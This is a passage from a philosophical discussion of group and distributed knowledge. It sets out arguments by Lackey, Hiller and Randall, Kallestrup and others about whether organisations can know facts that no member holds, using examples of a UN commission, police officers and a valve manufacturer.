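The column for the lost files shows that distributed knowledge depends on who belongs to the group. The present staff do not have distributed knowledge that the seals will crack, because none of them has either piece of information. But in epistemic logic one can ascribe knowledge even to a wire, so the archive can also count as a member. The group then has this distributed knowledge, however bad the index is.

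None of the philosophical accounts implies that the company with the lost files knows this. On Bird's account, the separate documents might count as statements the company has produced, but the conclusion does not, and it plays no part in any decision. Habgood-Coote requires members who know parts of the answer, and the company has none. Hiller and Randall would treat the documents like the clue in the police archive.

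The two employees meet Habgood-Coote's requirement about partial knowledge, but the company is still not disposed to act on the conclusion. A jury given the instruction from the Bank of New England case could still find that the company knew. The computer gives the company a way to act, but no current member knows either part of the answer, so the company does not meet Habgood-Coote's conditions. He offers them only as sufficient conditions, so he could still accept that the company knows in some other way.

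In the case of the lost files, the company can't even obtain the knowledge, because nobody there can find them. The two clerks couldn't obtain it either, because their forms had no box for the version of the contract. So a group can have distributed knowledge without being in a position to know. Distributed knowledge means only that the members' combined information is enough to settle the question.

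### Action and responsibility

Lackey argues that group knowledge becomes disconnected from action if no member has to be aware of it. Normally, someone who knows a fact can reasonably act on it. In an example she adapts from Deborah Tollefsen, 47 members of a UN commission enter data into a computer. It calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising, and automatically sends this result to the *New York Times* without any member seeing it. If the commission then voted on extra funding for programmes for Latinos, its members would have no reason to vote for it, so the commission's supposed knowledge would make no difference to what it did.

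Her own view is that at least some of the members responsible for a group's position must themselves hold the relevant justified belief. She also doubts that the computer's message to the newspaper is an action by the commission, just as an automatic door's opening is not an action by the door.

Hiller and Randall reply that knowledge guides action only under suitable conditions. A person caught off guard may answer a question wrongly despite knowing the right answer. Similarly, asking members to vote without showing them the result is the wrong way to use what the commission knows. Suppose instead that the commission decides in advance to support extra funding if the birth rate is rising. When the result comes in, an intern who has not seen it could press a button that casts the vote automatically. The result would then explain the commission's vote.

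This reply works for decisions the commission has planned for. But a person who knows that the birth rate is rising can use that fact for a purpose nobody foresaw, such as deciding how many translators a hospital will need. The commission can't do this until somebody reads the result. Hiller and Randall accept that groups are less flexible than people in this way, and say we should not expect group knowledge to work exactly like individual knowledge.

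Kallestrup replies to Lackey that a group's members can divide the action among themselves as well as the knowledge. In another of Bird's examples, a physicist proves p, a mathematician proves that p implies q, and an assistant publishes the conclusion once both have sent in their results. At that point neither researcher knows that together they have proved q, but each acts on the part he or she knows. Their arrangement connects these actions to the conclusion, so Kallestrup thinks that the team knows q. Unlike Hiller and Randall, he holds that group knowledge must depend on the members' states, activities and relations, and that archives and websites cannot contribute to it independently.

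Lackey's second objection is that if a group knows whatever its members could find out, nobody can criticise it for failing to find out. Someone who leaves an envelope sealed despite having good reason to open it should have known what was inside, but did not know.

Lackey applies this to three police officers in Chicago. One knows that a seven-year-old boy is missing. Another, who lives next door to the boy, saw him leave home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third saw a child of that age in such a T-shirt walking with a man in a park. None of them knows what the others know. Lackey thinks Bird would have to say the police department knows that the child in the park is probably the missing boy, even though no officer has any reason to intervene.

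Hiller and Randall agree that the department does not know this, because it has no working system for putting the reports together. They add that it probably should have known, and that an auditor could recommend a better system. In their revised example, officers send their reports to a central computer, which matches them, turns on a light and prints the result. The department now knows where the boy probably is, even if nobody reads the printout, and it is to blame if it does nothing. If the computer breaks down without anyone noticing, the department no longer knows, although every officer has the same information as before.

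The officers' facts also show that group knowledge can go beyond distributed knowledge. Another child could have been wearing the same T-shirt, so the facts make it likely that the boy in the park is the missing child but do not imply it. People and organisations often accept such a conclusion as knowledge if the evidence is strong enough and the conclusion turns out to be true.

The two appeals courts also divide over the difference between knowing and being to blame for not knowing. The Washington court noted that Congress had wanted to impose only a "limited duty to inquire" on contractors. Its approach fits the police example better than the Boston court's, because it allows that an organisation may not have known something it should have known.

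Whether a group should have known something depends partly on how hard it would have been to find out. The valve manufacturer would have little excuse if the two employees who wrote the documents shared an office and had both been asked to check the pipeline order. It would have a better excuse if the documents were among millions of others and nobody had reason to suspect the valves. The staff could have the same distributed knowledge in both cases.
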